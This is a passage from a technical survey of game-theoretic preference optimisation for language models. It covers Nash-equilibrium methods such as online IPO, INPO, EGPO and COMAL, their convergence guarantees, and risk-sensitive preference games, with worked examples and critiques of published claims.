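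log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) = w(a)/β + constant,

where w(a) is the win rate of a against μ. This is the best reply to μ in the penalised game. Ordinary IPO, which uses a fixed dataset, thus finds the best reply to whatever policy wrote the data. In online IPO the current policy writes the data, so training comes to rest only at a policy that is the best reply to itself. That is the single equation from the penalised game again, and its only solution is the regularised equilibrium. (Calandriello and colleagues call this policy the minimiser of the online loss. It is more precisely a resting point, since the data change whenever the policy does.)

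They also prove that the average online IPO update points in the same direction as a self-play update, which changes the policy to increase its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. The two updates can differ in step size, which changing the learning rate can correct, and in noise, because an IPO update adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair.

Generating the data online is not enough by itself to reach the equilibrium. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) also trains on pairs, but it assumes the Bradley-Terry model. In the earlier game with two responses, where P(a,b) = 0.8, the reference is uniform and β = 0.3, the equilibrium gives a probability 0.731, while online DPO settles at 0.990. Online DPO converts the 80 per cent win probability into a score gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, whereas a's win rate in the game is only 0.3 higher than b's. Calandriello and colleagues prove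 that with two responses the methods reach the same policy only when preferences are evenly split. Online DPO also trains one policy, but towards a different target, which is the ordinary RLHF solution when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

The experiment used models with 770 million parameters, trained to summarise articles, and a larger model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries. It preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's 60.8 per cent of the time, and to those of a model trained on a reward score 79.1 per cent of the time. The paper takes these results as a sign that online IPO is closer to the equilibrium. The evidence is weak, because an equilibrium policy must win at least half the time even against an opponent trained specifically to beat it, and none of the rivals was trained to do that.

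### Conversations with several turns

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to conversations in which the model and a user take turns. A rater compares two complete conversations that began with the same prompt. A policy is now a rule for choosing what the model writes next, given the conversation so far. The two conversations' win probabilities still sum to one, so the copying argument again gives a value of 1/2.

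Proving that an equilibrium exists takes more work, because the minimax theorem requires that players can mix policies. If one policy is always formal and another always casual, averaging them separately at every turn would produce conversations that switch between styles, which neither policy would write. Shani and colleagues solve this by weighting each policy, at every point in the conversation, by how likely it was to have reached that point. After a formal opening, the formal policy gets all the weight. To prove that the equilibrium is unique, they show that their training algorithm converges to any equilibrium the penalised game has, and one sequence of policies can't converge to two different limits.

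The single equation also carries over, with one copy for each point x that a conversation can reach:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(Q(x,y)/β).

Here Q(x,y) is the probability that the conversation will win if the model writes y next, minus the KL penalties expected later. The rival conversation starts from the original prompt, not from x, so a turn is good only if it leads to a conversation that can beat complete alternatives, including ones that never pass through x. Shani and colleagues point out that an ordinary single response is a special case, in which each token counts as a turn and no user replies in between.

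In a test of the approach, a model learned to teach a topic to a simulated student, with Google's Gemini Ultra supplying the preferences. At 3 billion parameters, a version of the algorithm that mixes the current policy with the reference policy during self-play beat reward-based training on whole conversations 86.1 per cent of the time. Gemini Ultra also judged the results, so this figure measures how well the model learned Gemini Ultra's preferences, which may differ from people's.

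The proofs treat each point in the conversation separately, as if the policy were a lookup table, and do not cover neural networks. They also treat the user as part of the environment, so the user's replies can be random, but their probabilities must stay the same throughout training, as they did for the simulated student. If training also changed the user's policy, the user would become another player with a different role, and antisymmetry between two copies of the assistant would no longer be enough to justify training a single policy.

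## Whether training one policy reaches the equilibrium

The preference game always has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, but a policy that trains against itself may never converge to it. With cyclic preferences, the simplest form of self-play circles the equilibrium and moves further away with every update. The average of the policies produced during training converges, but developers deploy the last policy. Most recent algorithms therefore change the update so that the last policy converges too.

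### Plain self-play on rock-paper-scissors

Let w_t(a) be the win rate of response a against the current policy π_t. The *multiplicative weights* update shifts probability towards responses that win:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a) · exp(η w_t(a)).

The step size η controls how far the policy moves in one round. SPPO (self-play preference optimisation) trains a language model to make this update. According to *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026), iterative IPO, which resets its reference to the latest policy in every round, does the same.

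In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the stronger option always wins. In this example, the policy starts by playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, with η = 2. Against this policy, paper wins 62.5 per cent of the time, rock 50 per cent and scissors 37.5 per cent. The update multiplies the ratio of paper's probability to rock's by e^0.25, or about 1.28, and divides the ratio of scissors' probability to rock's by the same factor. The last column gives KL(π*‖π_t), the divergence between the equilibrium (one third each) and the policy.

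| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.316 | 0.192 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.607 | 0.182 | 0.155 |
| 8 | 0.089 | 0.202 | 0.709 | 0.354 |
| 12 | 0.663 | 0.027 | 0.310 | 0.634 |

The policy favours rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again, more strongly each time. A smaller step slows the drift but can't reverse it. In this game the equilibrium mixture wins exactly half the time against any policy, so one update changes the distance by

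log Σₐ π_t(a) exp(η(w_t(a) − 1/2)).

A policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2, so w_t(a) − 1/2 averages to zero under π_t. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the sum is at least one and the distance never falls. The same argument applies to any preference game with an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability.

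The average policy over rounds 0 to 11 is much harder to beat than the round-12 policy. It plays 26.5 per cent rock, 33.1 per cent paper and 40.3 per cent scissors. Its best challenger, which always plays rock, beats it only 53.6 per cent of the time, whereas always playing paper beats the round-12 policy 67.7 per cent of the time. As the previous section showed, the best challenger's advantage over the average policy equals the learner's regret per round. For multiplicative weights with n responses and a step size suited to a run of T rounds, this regret is at most √(ln n / (2T)). With three responses and 10,000 rounds, the bound is under one percentage point. Getting within ε of equilibrium this way takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

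A developer working with language models, however, would have to keep every policy. Eighteen rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model would leave 288 gigabytes of weights to store and serve. Averaging the weights would not average the policies. The 2024 preprint of *COMAL* notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had deployed such an average of policies.

### Damping the circles with a fixed reference

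The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference, and a strong enough pull turns the outward spiral into an inward one. INPO (iterative Nash policy optimisation) uses the update

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(a)^(ηβ) · exp(η w_t(a)).

If the policy stops changing, this becomes the equation for the regularised equilibrium. To apply the update to a language model, INPO samples pairs of responses from the current policy, gets a preference label for each pair, and minimises a squared loss like IPO's. RSPO (regularised self-play policy optimisation) similarly adds to SPPO a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

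The step size η must be small enough for the pull to outweigh the drift. Near the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, with a uniform reference, the INPO update moves towards the equilibrium only if η is below 2β/(β² + 1/12). This limit is about 2.1 when β = 0.1 and 0.24 when β = 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if η is at most β/(β² + 1/2), each round multiplies the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ/2. This is *linear convergence*, meaning that the error falls by at least a fixed proportion each round.

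Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, list a slower rate for INPO, with error proportional to 1/T, and note that INPO's original analysis assumes the policy stays close to the reference. Both rates are upper bounds, so they don't contradict each other.

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed, changes the opponent as well. It first forms the mixture

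m_t(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(a)^(ηβ),

and then updates from that mixture, using win rates against it:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ m_t(a) · exp(η P(a ≻ m_t)).

With a fixed step size η, the last iterate converges to a point near the regularised equilibrium but not exactly at it, because the policy stops changing when it is a best reply to the mixture rather than to itself. The error bound has one term that shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per round and another, proportional to η/β, that stays constant. Using a smaller step size for longer runs removes the second term but slows overall convergence to a rate of 1/T.

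MPO (magnetic preference optimisation) keeps the current policy as the opponent and calls its reference a magnet. While the magnet ρ stays fixed, the update is

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) · ρ(a)^(ηβ) · exp(η w_t(a))]^(1/(1+ηβ)).

This is INPO's update with step size η/(1 + ηβ) and ρ as the reference. So the difference between the convergence rates Zhou and colleagues give, linear for MPO and 1/T for INPO, comes from the published proofs. The algorithms differ in that MPO moves the magnet from time to time.

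There is a reason to move it. A fixed reference leads to the regularised equilibrium, which a challenger can beat in the original game. Rearranging the equilibrium equation bounds how badly:

w(a) − 1/2 ≤ β log(1/π_ref(a)).

With a uniform reference over n responses, the right-hand side is β log n, so a small β gives nearly the original equilibrium. The bound is much weaker for language models. If each token in a 200-token response has probability 0.37 under the reference, log(1/π_ref(a)) is about 200, and the bound is uninformative unless β is below 0.0025.

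### Looking ahead before each step

Plain self-play overshoots because it responds to an opponent that is about to move. When the policy shifts from rock towards paper, so does its opponent, and the win rates that justified the shift are already out of date. The *extragradient* method makes a provisional step, measures win rates there, and then goes back and makes the real step with the new measurements. EGPO (extragradient preference optimisation) applies this to the penalised game:

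π_half(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(a)^(ηβ) · exp(η P(a ≻ π_t)),

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(a)^(ηβ) · exp(η P(a ≻ π_half)).

The provisional step is the INPO update, and the correction starts again from π_t. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the correction brings the policy closer to equilibrium even without a penalty. The provisional step goes from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.492, 0.316, 0.192), as in the first round of the table. Against that policy, rock wins 43.8 per cent of the time, paper 65.0 per cent and scissors 41.2 per cent. Applying those win rates to the starting policy gives (0.447, 0.341, 0.212). The distance from equilibrium falls from 0.057 to 0.045, whereas the provisional step alone raised it to 0.072.

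Zhou and colleagues adapted the method from a two-player algorithm to a single policy. They prove that the last iterate converges linearly to the regularised equilibrium, with each update multiplying the error by 1 − ηβ. If the win rates are noisy estimates, the error shrinks at the same rate but levels off at an amount that depends on the noise. If the reference is uniform and β = ε/(4 log n), the last iterate gets within ε of the original equilibrium in about 1/ε updates, ignoring logarithmic factors.

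EGPO's advantage over INPO comes from its step size η, which doesn't have to shrink with β. With three responses and β = 0.01, the theorem of Liu and colleagues guarantees that INPO's error falls by a factor of e in about 10,000 rounds. Zhou and colleagues guarantee the same for EGPO in about 700 updates, each of which needs two sets of win rates. But their theorem requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. For a language model, n is so large that the theorem guarantees almost no progress per update. The bound on INPO's step size doesn't depend on n.

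EGPO also avoids *nested optimisation*. INPO, MPO and SPPO define each new policy as the minimiser of a loss, but in practice developers take only a few gradient steps towards it, which leaves an error that is usually left out of the proofs. Each of EGPO's half-updates is a single gradient step on a three-response version of the online IPO loss. Two responses, a and b, come from a broad sampling distribution, and the third, c, comes from the opponent (π_t for the provisional step and π_half for the correction). The loss pushes the policy to raise the probability of a relative to b if a did better against c. In theory, a and b should be drawn uniformly from all responses, but most of those would be gibberish, so the experiments sample from the current model at a high temperature instead.

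An *optimistic* update gets a similar effect from one set of win rates per round, by using the previous round's win rates to predict the next change:

log π_{t+1}(a) = log π_t(a) + η(2w_t(a) − w_{t−1}(a)) + constant.

Near the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium of one third each, with η = 0.5, plain updates increase the policy's deviation from equilibrium by about 1.0 per cent per round. Optimistic updates eventually reduce it by about 1.1 per cent per round. ONPO (optimistic Nash policy optimisation) builds on optimistic updates and brings the average policy within ε of the original equilibrium in about 1/ε rounds, while SPPO takes about 1/ε².

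Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove a stronger result for the basic optimistic update. After an initial phase that may oscillate, the last iterate converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game, with no penalty and hence no bias. The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This assumption is reasonable for rock-paper-scissors but not for language. Any response that loses on average to an equilibrium policy has probability zero in every equilibrium, and a language model can produce unlimited gibberish that loses in this way. Even where the assumption holds, the guaranteed rate depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that the last iterate of this update can converge arbitrarily slowly in some games,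 even with two options per player.

### Refreshing the reference

COMAL (convergent meta-alignment algorithm) approaches the original equilibrium through a series of penalised games. It solves the game with the current reference, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats:

π_{t+1} = the regularised equilibrium with π_ref = π_t.

Any method for penalised games can do the inner solving, and Liu and colleagues use INPO. The penalty strength doesn't have to shrink over time, because each new equilibrium is at least as close to the original one as the last. The proof takes a few lines. The regularised equilibrium equation gives

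log(π_{t+1}(a)/π_t(a)) = P(a ≻ π_{t+1})/β − log Z.

Average both sides over an original equilibrium π*, then over π_{t+1}, and subtract:

KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + (P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2)/β.

π* wins at least half the time against any policy, so the right-hand side is never negative, and the policy gets closer to π* by at least the divergence between the old and new references. In the rock-paper-scissors example with β = 0.5, the first refresh changes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.458, 0.321, 0.221) and reduces the distance from 0.057 to 0.044, almost as much as the look-ahead step does.

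Liu and colleagues prove that the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium uses every response that the initial policy can produce. This is again a strong assumption for language, but the inequality above holds without it. MPO's moving magnet follows the same scheme, although according to Liu and colleagues, MPO's theory requires solving each penalised game exactly, while their own allows approximate solutions.

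The table lists the published guarantees for exact updates, leaving out logarithmic factors. T is the number of rounds, and ε is the permitted distance from equilibrium.

| Method | Target | Policy that converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Original | Average | About 1/ε² rounds |
| ONPO | Original | Average | About 1/ε rounds |
| INPO | Regularised | Last | Error of order 1/T; linear in Liu and colleagues' analysis |
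| Nash-MD | Regularised | Last | Error of order 1/T |
| MPO | Regularised; original if the magnet moves | Last | Linear for a fixed magnet; sources differ on the original game |
| EGPO | Regularised; original if β is small | Last | Linear; about 1/ε updates for the original game |
| COMAL | Original | Last | Converges; about 1/ε² inner rounds if β is of order ε |
| Optimistic weights | Original | Last | Linear after an initial phase, if an equilibrium uses every response |

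For MPO in the original game, Zhou and colleagues list convergence with no stated rate, whereas Chen and colleagues list about 1/ε² rounds.

### Tests on small games

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a game with three responses, in which b beats a 90 per cent of the time, c beats b 90 per cent of the time, and a beats c 80 per cent of the time. The rule for three-way cycles in the previous section gives equilibrium probabilities of 4/11 for a, 3/11 for b and 4/11 for c. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO all cycled away from this equilibrium. INPO converged to the solution of the penalised game, where a challenger keeps a constant advantage. Only COMAL converged to the equilibrium, with its error falling by orders of magnitude over thousands of updates. These results match the theory closely, as expected in a game where the updates can be exact.

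Zhou and colleagues also simulated small games, but measured the distance to the regularised equilibrium. EGPO's error fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as linear convergence predicts, and its advantage over the other methods was largest at β = 0.01, the weakest penalty they tried. With stronger penalties, ordinary mirror descent (essentially INPO) did about as well as EGPO. Nash-MD levelled off at a larger error, as its bound predicts.

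### Tests on language models

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on language using Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy as the judge, whose preferences counted as the truth, and trained another on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and harmful answers. After ten passes over the data, they kept the two checkpoints of each method that did best against the reference model. EGPO's checkpoints beat the reference about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for Nash-MD and 70 to 72 per cent for MPO. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat Nash-MD 53 to 56 per cent of the time and MPO 51 to 53 per cent. The margin over MPO is small, and each EGPO update takes two gradient steps.

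MPO beat Nash-MD by a few points in most direct comparisons, although its win rate against the reference was lower than Nash-MD's. Zhou and colleagues describe this as non-transitive behaviour. Both methods beat the reference, so the results don't form a cycle, but they do show that a win rate against one fixed opponent is a poor way to rank methods that aim at an equilibrium.

The COMAL experiments used larger models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The judge was an equal mixture of two reward models, and a single Bradley-Terry model can't generally reproduce such a mixture. Training ran for 18 rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. COMAL ran INPO with a new reference policy every six rounds. The same judge then compared the finished models on AlpacaEval prompts.

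| COMAL's win rate against | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| IPO, one pass | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| DPO, one pass | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |

The Qwen column is the fairer comparison because every method used the same penalty on each update (0.002) for the whole run. COMAL's lead was smaller there than on Llama. On Llama, iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated sharply from the seventh round, so the table uses their best checkpoints. COMAL avoided this, but after six rounds it also switched from a penalty of 0.002 to a much stronger one of 0.1. The other methods used one strength throughout, so the switch may explain some of COMAL's lead on Llama.

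COMAL's lead mostly disappears when GPT-4 is the judge. With Llama, COMAL scored 53.5 on AlpacaEval against 50.6 for iterative IPO, but 41.3 against 43.8 on the harder Arena-Hard. With Qwen, iterative IPO was slightly ahead on both. These benchmarks compare each model with a fixed opponent, which is not what COMAL optimises for.

The convergence theorems don't cover these runs either. In this notation, a penalty of 0.002 on each update means η = 500, and the experiments set ηβ to 1/3, so β was about 0.00067. With that β, Liu and colleagues' bound for linear convergence would allow a step size of at most 0.0013. A short round of training probably moves the model much less than a full update with η = 500 would, but how much less is unknown. Neither study tested its final policy against a policy trained to beat it, so the earlier caution about online IPO's win rates applies here too.

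### What offline data must cover

Most of these methods collect new comparisons as the policy changes. A developer using a fixed dataset also needs it to contain the right comparisons. When a single agent learns from fixed data, it is enough in theory for the data to cover what the best policy does. In a game, the data must also cover every pairing in which one player uses the equilibrium policy and the other uses any other policy. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) calls this condition *unilateral coverage*.

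Suppose there are 100 possible responses and the equilibrium is always to answer a. The data must show how a fares against each of the other 99, because any of them might beat it. The other 4,851 of the 4,950 possible pairs are unnecessary. But if the equilibrium is a mixture of all 100 responses, the data must cover every pair. These counts assume that responses reveal nothing about each other; a model that generalises between similar responses needs fewer comparisons. Symmetry helps a little, because a comparison of a with b also gives b's win rate against a, so data that covers one player's deviations also covers the other's. But a dataset made up entirely of the equilibrium policy's own responses still can't show whether that policy is an equilibrium, even though it is the only policy the developer wants to train.

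Given such coverage, the KL penalty makes learning from fixed data efficient. Earlier methods relied on *pessimism*, which underrates responses that the data cover poorly, and their error bounds shrank like 1/√n for n comparisons. Zhang and colleagues fit the win probabilities by least squares, solve the penalised game without pessimism, and prove a bound of order 1/n. Roughly, errors of size δ in the estimated win rates shift the policy's logits by δ/β, and the resulting loss in the penalised payoff is β times the square of that shift, or δ²/β. Since δ shrinks like 1/√n, the loss shrinks like 1/n, though the bound is larger when β is small. The proof also uses antisymmetry to stop errors in the two players' policies from amplifying each other.

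Solving the estimated game exactly is impractical for large models, so the analysis also covers a self-play version. After T updates, the last iterate has the same statistical error as the exact solution, plus an optimisation error of order 1/√T. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) extends the approach to games whose payoffs don't sum to a constant.

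Generating new data during training may not solve the coverage problem. INPO draws both responses in each pair from the current policy, so it may never sample a response that would beat the policy but has a tiny probability under it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* argues that online methods need to search for such responses deliberately. Its algorithm, ENPO, does this with an adversarial policy, which removes an exponential dependence on the KL penalty parameter from the regret bound. ENPO does not require training a separate preference model.

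## Players who share one attitude to risk

The methods described so far assume that players care only about their average win rate. But two responses can have the same average even if one wins about half the time against every rival, while the other beats most rivals easily and loses badly to a few. Horwitz and colleagues study players who prefer the steadier response. With such preferences, the players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant, which was the property that justified training a single policy. If both players have the same attitude to risk, however, the game is still symmetric, and Horwitz and colleagues argue that one policy is still enough. A symmetric equilibrium always exists in these games, but their claim that it is the only equilibrium can be false when the KL penalty is weak.

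### The value of an uncertain score

A player's *certainty equivalent* for an uncertain score is the sure score it values just as much. For a player who cares only about averages, this is the mean. For a risk-averse player it is lower. Horwitz and colleagues use two formulas. The first is *entropic risk*,

CE_τ(Z) = −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τZ)],

where Z is the score and τ > 0 measures risk aversion. When τ is small, this is roughly the mean minus τ/2 times the variance. As τ grows, it approaches the worst possible score.

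The second is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. It can also be written as

CVaR_α(Z) = max over t of { t − E[max(0, t − Z)]/α },

which is convenient for training because t can be learned along with the policy. At α = 1 it equals the mean.

Suppose a response scores 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its value depends heavily on the measure:

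| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.500 |
| Entropic, τ = 1 | 0.447 |
| Entropic, τ = 5 | 0.291 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0.233 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 0.100 |

Both formulas are *translation invariant*, meaning that adding a constant c to the score adds c to its value. The paper's main results depend on this property.

The paper's general definition of a risk measure contains a mistake. One rule requires R(X) ≤ R(Y) whenever the score X is never lower than the score Y. Another, translation invariance, requires R(X + c) = R(X) + c. The first rule treats R as a measure of danger, while the second treats it as a measure of worth. No function can satisfy both: for sure scores of 0 and 1, the first rule requires R(1) ≤ R(0), but the second requires R(1) = R(0) + 1. Entropic risk and CVaR, as written above, follow the second rule and break the first. Reversing the first rule and the definition's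 convexity inequality, which has the same problem, corrects the definition. This change doesn't affect the proof that the equilibrium is symmetric, which uses only translation invariance.

### The risk-sensitive preference game

In the ordinary game, a response's payoff is its average win rate against the opponent's policy. The risk-sensitive game replaces this average with a certainty equivalent. Let c(a,π′) be the certainty equivalent of P(a,b) when the opponent draws b from π′. A player using π then receives

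Σₐ π(a) c(a,π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref).

The best reply to π′ gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(c(a,π′)/β). This is the earlier formula with the certainty equivalent c(a,π′) in place of the win rate.

The risk here, and in the main theorems, comes from the opponent's choice of response. Each entry of P is already an average over annotators, so this kind of risk aversion cannot detect the divisive responses that partly motivated the paper. Detecting them requires a certainty equivalent over annotators or groups of annotators, which the framework also allows. Risk aversion over groups changes the equilibrium, as risk aversion over opponents does. The framework also allows risk aversion over prompts and over the response pairs used in training, but these only change which cases training concentrates on.

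### Symmetric, but no longer constant-sum

Suppose one player scores 1 or 0 with equal probability and the other scores the opposite, so their scores always add up to 1. If both players consider only the worst half of their outcomes, each values its prospect at 0, so the values add up to 0. Horwitz and colleagues give a similar example with a coin toss X. They put the CVaR of X at 0 and that of −X at −1 for every α between 0 and 1, but those values are correct only up to α = 1/2. At α = 3/4 the correct values are 1/3 and −2/3, which still don't add up to 0.

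Lemma 1 of the paper recovers part of the lost structure. It records the second player's score as the negative of the opponent's win probability, so the second player values response a at R(−P(b,a)), where b is the opponent's response. The first player values the same response at R(P(a,b)). Since P(a,b) = 1 − P(b,a), translation invariance gives

R(P(a,b)) = 1 + R(−P(b,a)).

When the two players face the same opponent policy, their values for any response therefore differ by exactly one. Adding the same constant to every response's value doesn't change which responses are best, so both players have the same best replies.

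The lemma establishes symmetry, which the paper calls constant-sum structure "at the risk-adjusted payoff operator". The players' total payoff can still vary, as the example in the next subsection shows. If each player's score is the win probability of its own response, the game is already symmetric and the lemma isn't needed.

Theorem 1 then states that, for every β > 0, the game has a unique equilibrium, that both players use the same policy in it, and that this policy solves

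log π*(a) = log π_ref(a) + c(a,π*)/β − log Z.

The proof starts from "the unique Nash equilibrium", uses the lemma to write both players' conditions in the same form, and then swaps the players, as in the ordinary game. This shows that a unique equilibrium must be symmetric, but the proof assumes the uniqueness.

Two players with the same attitude to risk always have a symmetric equilibrium, even without that assumption. Certainty equivalents change continuously with the opponent's policy, so the fixed-point arguments for symmetric games apply, with or without a penalty.

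### A game with a safe response

The following example is calculated directly, not taken from a published paper. Responses A, B and C form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90 per cent of the time. A fourth response, S, is safe in that it wins 45 per cent of the time against each of the others.

| Row preferred to column | A | B | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
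| **B** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| **C** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| **S** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Risk-neutral players choose A, B and C with probability 1/3 each and never choose S, which wins only 45 per cent of the time against that mixture.

Suppose both players have entropic risk with τ = 5. Against the same mixture, A scores 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, which is worth 0.291 to them. S always scores 0.45, so both players want to switch to it. But if the opponent always plays S, A, B and C each score 0.55 for certain, better than the 0.5 from playing S. The symmetric equilibrium must therefore lie between the mixture and always playing S.

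Let s be the probability of S, with the rest split equally among A, B and C. Two responses have the same certainty equivalent when they have the same average of exp(−5 × score). For A, that average is 0.2332 against an opponent who plays A, B and C equally, and 0.0639 against S. For S, the corresponding numbers are 0.1054 and 0.0821. The condition is therefore

0.2332(1 − s) + 0.0639s = 0.1054(1 − s) + 0.0821s,

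which gives s = 0.876. Both players use the safe response about 88 per cent of the time, and each values the game at 0.493. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of risk measure. If the players use CVaR with the worst quarter of outcomes, the equilibrium probability of S is 89 per cent.

Playing safe lowers the average win rate. Against an opponent who always answers A, the 88 per cent policy wins only 45.6 per cent of the time. The ordinary equilibrium was attractive because it guaranteed winning at least half the time against any opponent, and this policy does not.

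The result also depends on treating each response as a separate gamble. The equal mixture of A, B and C wins half the time against each of the three, so across many draws it carries no risk. If the players applied their certainty equivalent to the policy's average win rate against each opposing response, that mixture would be worth 0.5 and they would have no reason to use S. Valuing responses one at a time makes sense if the concern is that a user sees only one response and gets no benefit from the others the model might have written.

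### One equilibrium or three

The game resembles Chicken, with S as swerving. If one player always plays S, the other does best by playing A, B or C. If the other mixes those three equally, S is the best reply. So always playing S against that mix is also an equilibrium, as is the same pair of policies with the players swapped.

In this equilibrium, the player who uses S gets 0.45 and the other gets 0.55, for a total of 1.00. The total is 0.986 in the symmetric equilibrium and only 0.582 if both players mix A, B and C equally. Two players who took turns in the two roles would therefore do slightly better on average than in the symmetric equilibrium.

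A KL penalty removes the extra equilibria only if it is strong enough. The table uses a uniform reference policy and considers policies that give A, B and C equal probability:

| Penalty β | Probability of S, symmetric equilibrium | Probability of S for each player, other equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 100% and 0% |
| 0.02 | 73.3% | 99.9% and 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 47% | No others |

The middle row can be checked by starting with the policy that plays S 2.7 per cent of the time. Against that policy, S is worth 0.156 more than A. The best reply therefore multiplies the odds of S over A by e^(0.156/0.02), or about 2,450, which gives S a probability of 99.9 per cent. Against that reply, S is worth 0.049 less than A, so the best reply multiplies the odds by e^(−0.049/0.02), or about 0.084, which gives S a probability of 2.7 per cent. Each policy is the best reply to the other, so Theorem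 1's claim of uniqueness is false at β = 0.02.

The two penalty strengths give different results because players react more sharply to each other when the penalty is weaker. At β = 0.02, if the opponent uses S one percentage point more often than in the symmetric equilibrium, the best reply uses it about 2.5 points less often, so a small difference between the players grows. At β = 0.1, the best reply changes by only 0.4 points, so the difference shrinks. The asymmetric equilibria appear when β falls below about 0.05.

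Elsewhere, Horwitz and colleagues say that quantal response equilibrium is known to be unique in finite games whenever β > 0, citing the 1995 article in which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it. That can't be true of all finite games, because the game in which both players score 1 for choosing the same response has three such equilibria at β = 0.2.

The regularised equilibrium is unique in two-player zero-sum games. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) relies on this uniqueness and credits McKelvey and Palfrey with the idea behind it. In other games, uniqueness needs further conditions, and *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) notes that researchers have not yet fully worked these out. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) derives one sufficient condition for a class of logit fixed-point equations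 and cites models with several equilibria. Risk aversion means the preference game is no longer zero-sum, so the uniqueness result for ordinary preference games does not carry over.

An appendix to the risk paper partly concedes the point. It warns that without an extra condition, the single-policy equation may have several solutions or none. (It always has at least one, by the existence argument above.)

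### When self-play converges

The extra condition limits how strongly a policy can reinforce its own changes. Let J(a,b) be the rate at which c(a,π) rises as the opponent shifts probability towards b. Take a small shift ξ in the policy, with entries that add up to zero and squares that add up to one. The sum

Σₐ Σ_b ξ(a) J(a,b) ξ(b)

is positive if the responses that gain probability also tend to gain value, so that the shift feeds on itself. The *risk-distortion eigenvalue* λ̄ is the largest value of this sum over all shifts and all policies. For risk-neutral players J is just P, and antisymmetry makes the sum zero.

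Horwitz and colleagues prove that if λ̄ is below β/2, the single-policy equation has one solution and the extragradient method converges to it linearly. Each update with step size η multiplies the error by about 1 − η(β − 2λ̄). Risk aversion can raise λ̄ above its risk-neutral value of zero, which slows the guaranteed convergence. λ̄ can't be negative, although the paper allows for that case, in which convergence would be faster. If the opponent mixes only two responses, a and b, the gap between a's score and b's is P(a,b) − 1/2 whichever one the opponent draws. By translation invariance, the gap between their certainty equivalents is also fixed, so shifting probability between a and b makes the sum exactly zero.

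This condition covers only shifts that both players make together, because a single policy plays both sides, so it can't rule out asymmetric equilibria, where the players use different policies. In the four-response game, S becomes less valuable when both players move towards it, and the shift dies out. But when one player moves towards S and the other moves away, each has more reason to continue. Ruling out asymmetric equilibria requires the paper's separate two-player condition, which covers independent shifts.

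The one-policy condition can also require a very strong penalty. In the four-response game with τ = 5, if the opponent always answers A and probability shifts from C to B, the sum is (cosh 4 − cosh 2)/5, or about 4.7, so the theorem applies only if β is above 9.4. With a penalty that strong and a uniform reference, the equilibrium gives S a probability of 25.3 per cent, barely above the reference policy's 25 per cent.

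Self-play can converge with a much weaker penalty, because convergence near an equilibrium depends on the feedback there, not at the worst possible policy. If INPO's update uses certainty equivalents in place of win rates, with η = 1, small imbalances among A, B and C shrink by about 4 per cent per round at β = 0.1 but grow by about 2 per cent per round at β = 0.02. The change from shrinking to growing happens at a β of about 0.045. At β = 0.02, neither a smaller step size nor EGPO's look-ahead step stops the growth, so a single policy trained with that penalty would spiral away from the symmetric equilibrium even though the equilibrium exists.

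This happens because a response always ties with itself. If the opponent plays A more often, a player who chooses A gets more certain ties and fewer gambles against B and C. This makes A more attractive to a risk-averse player, whereas a risk-neutral player has no such incentive.

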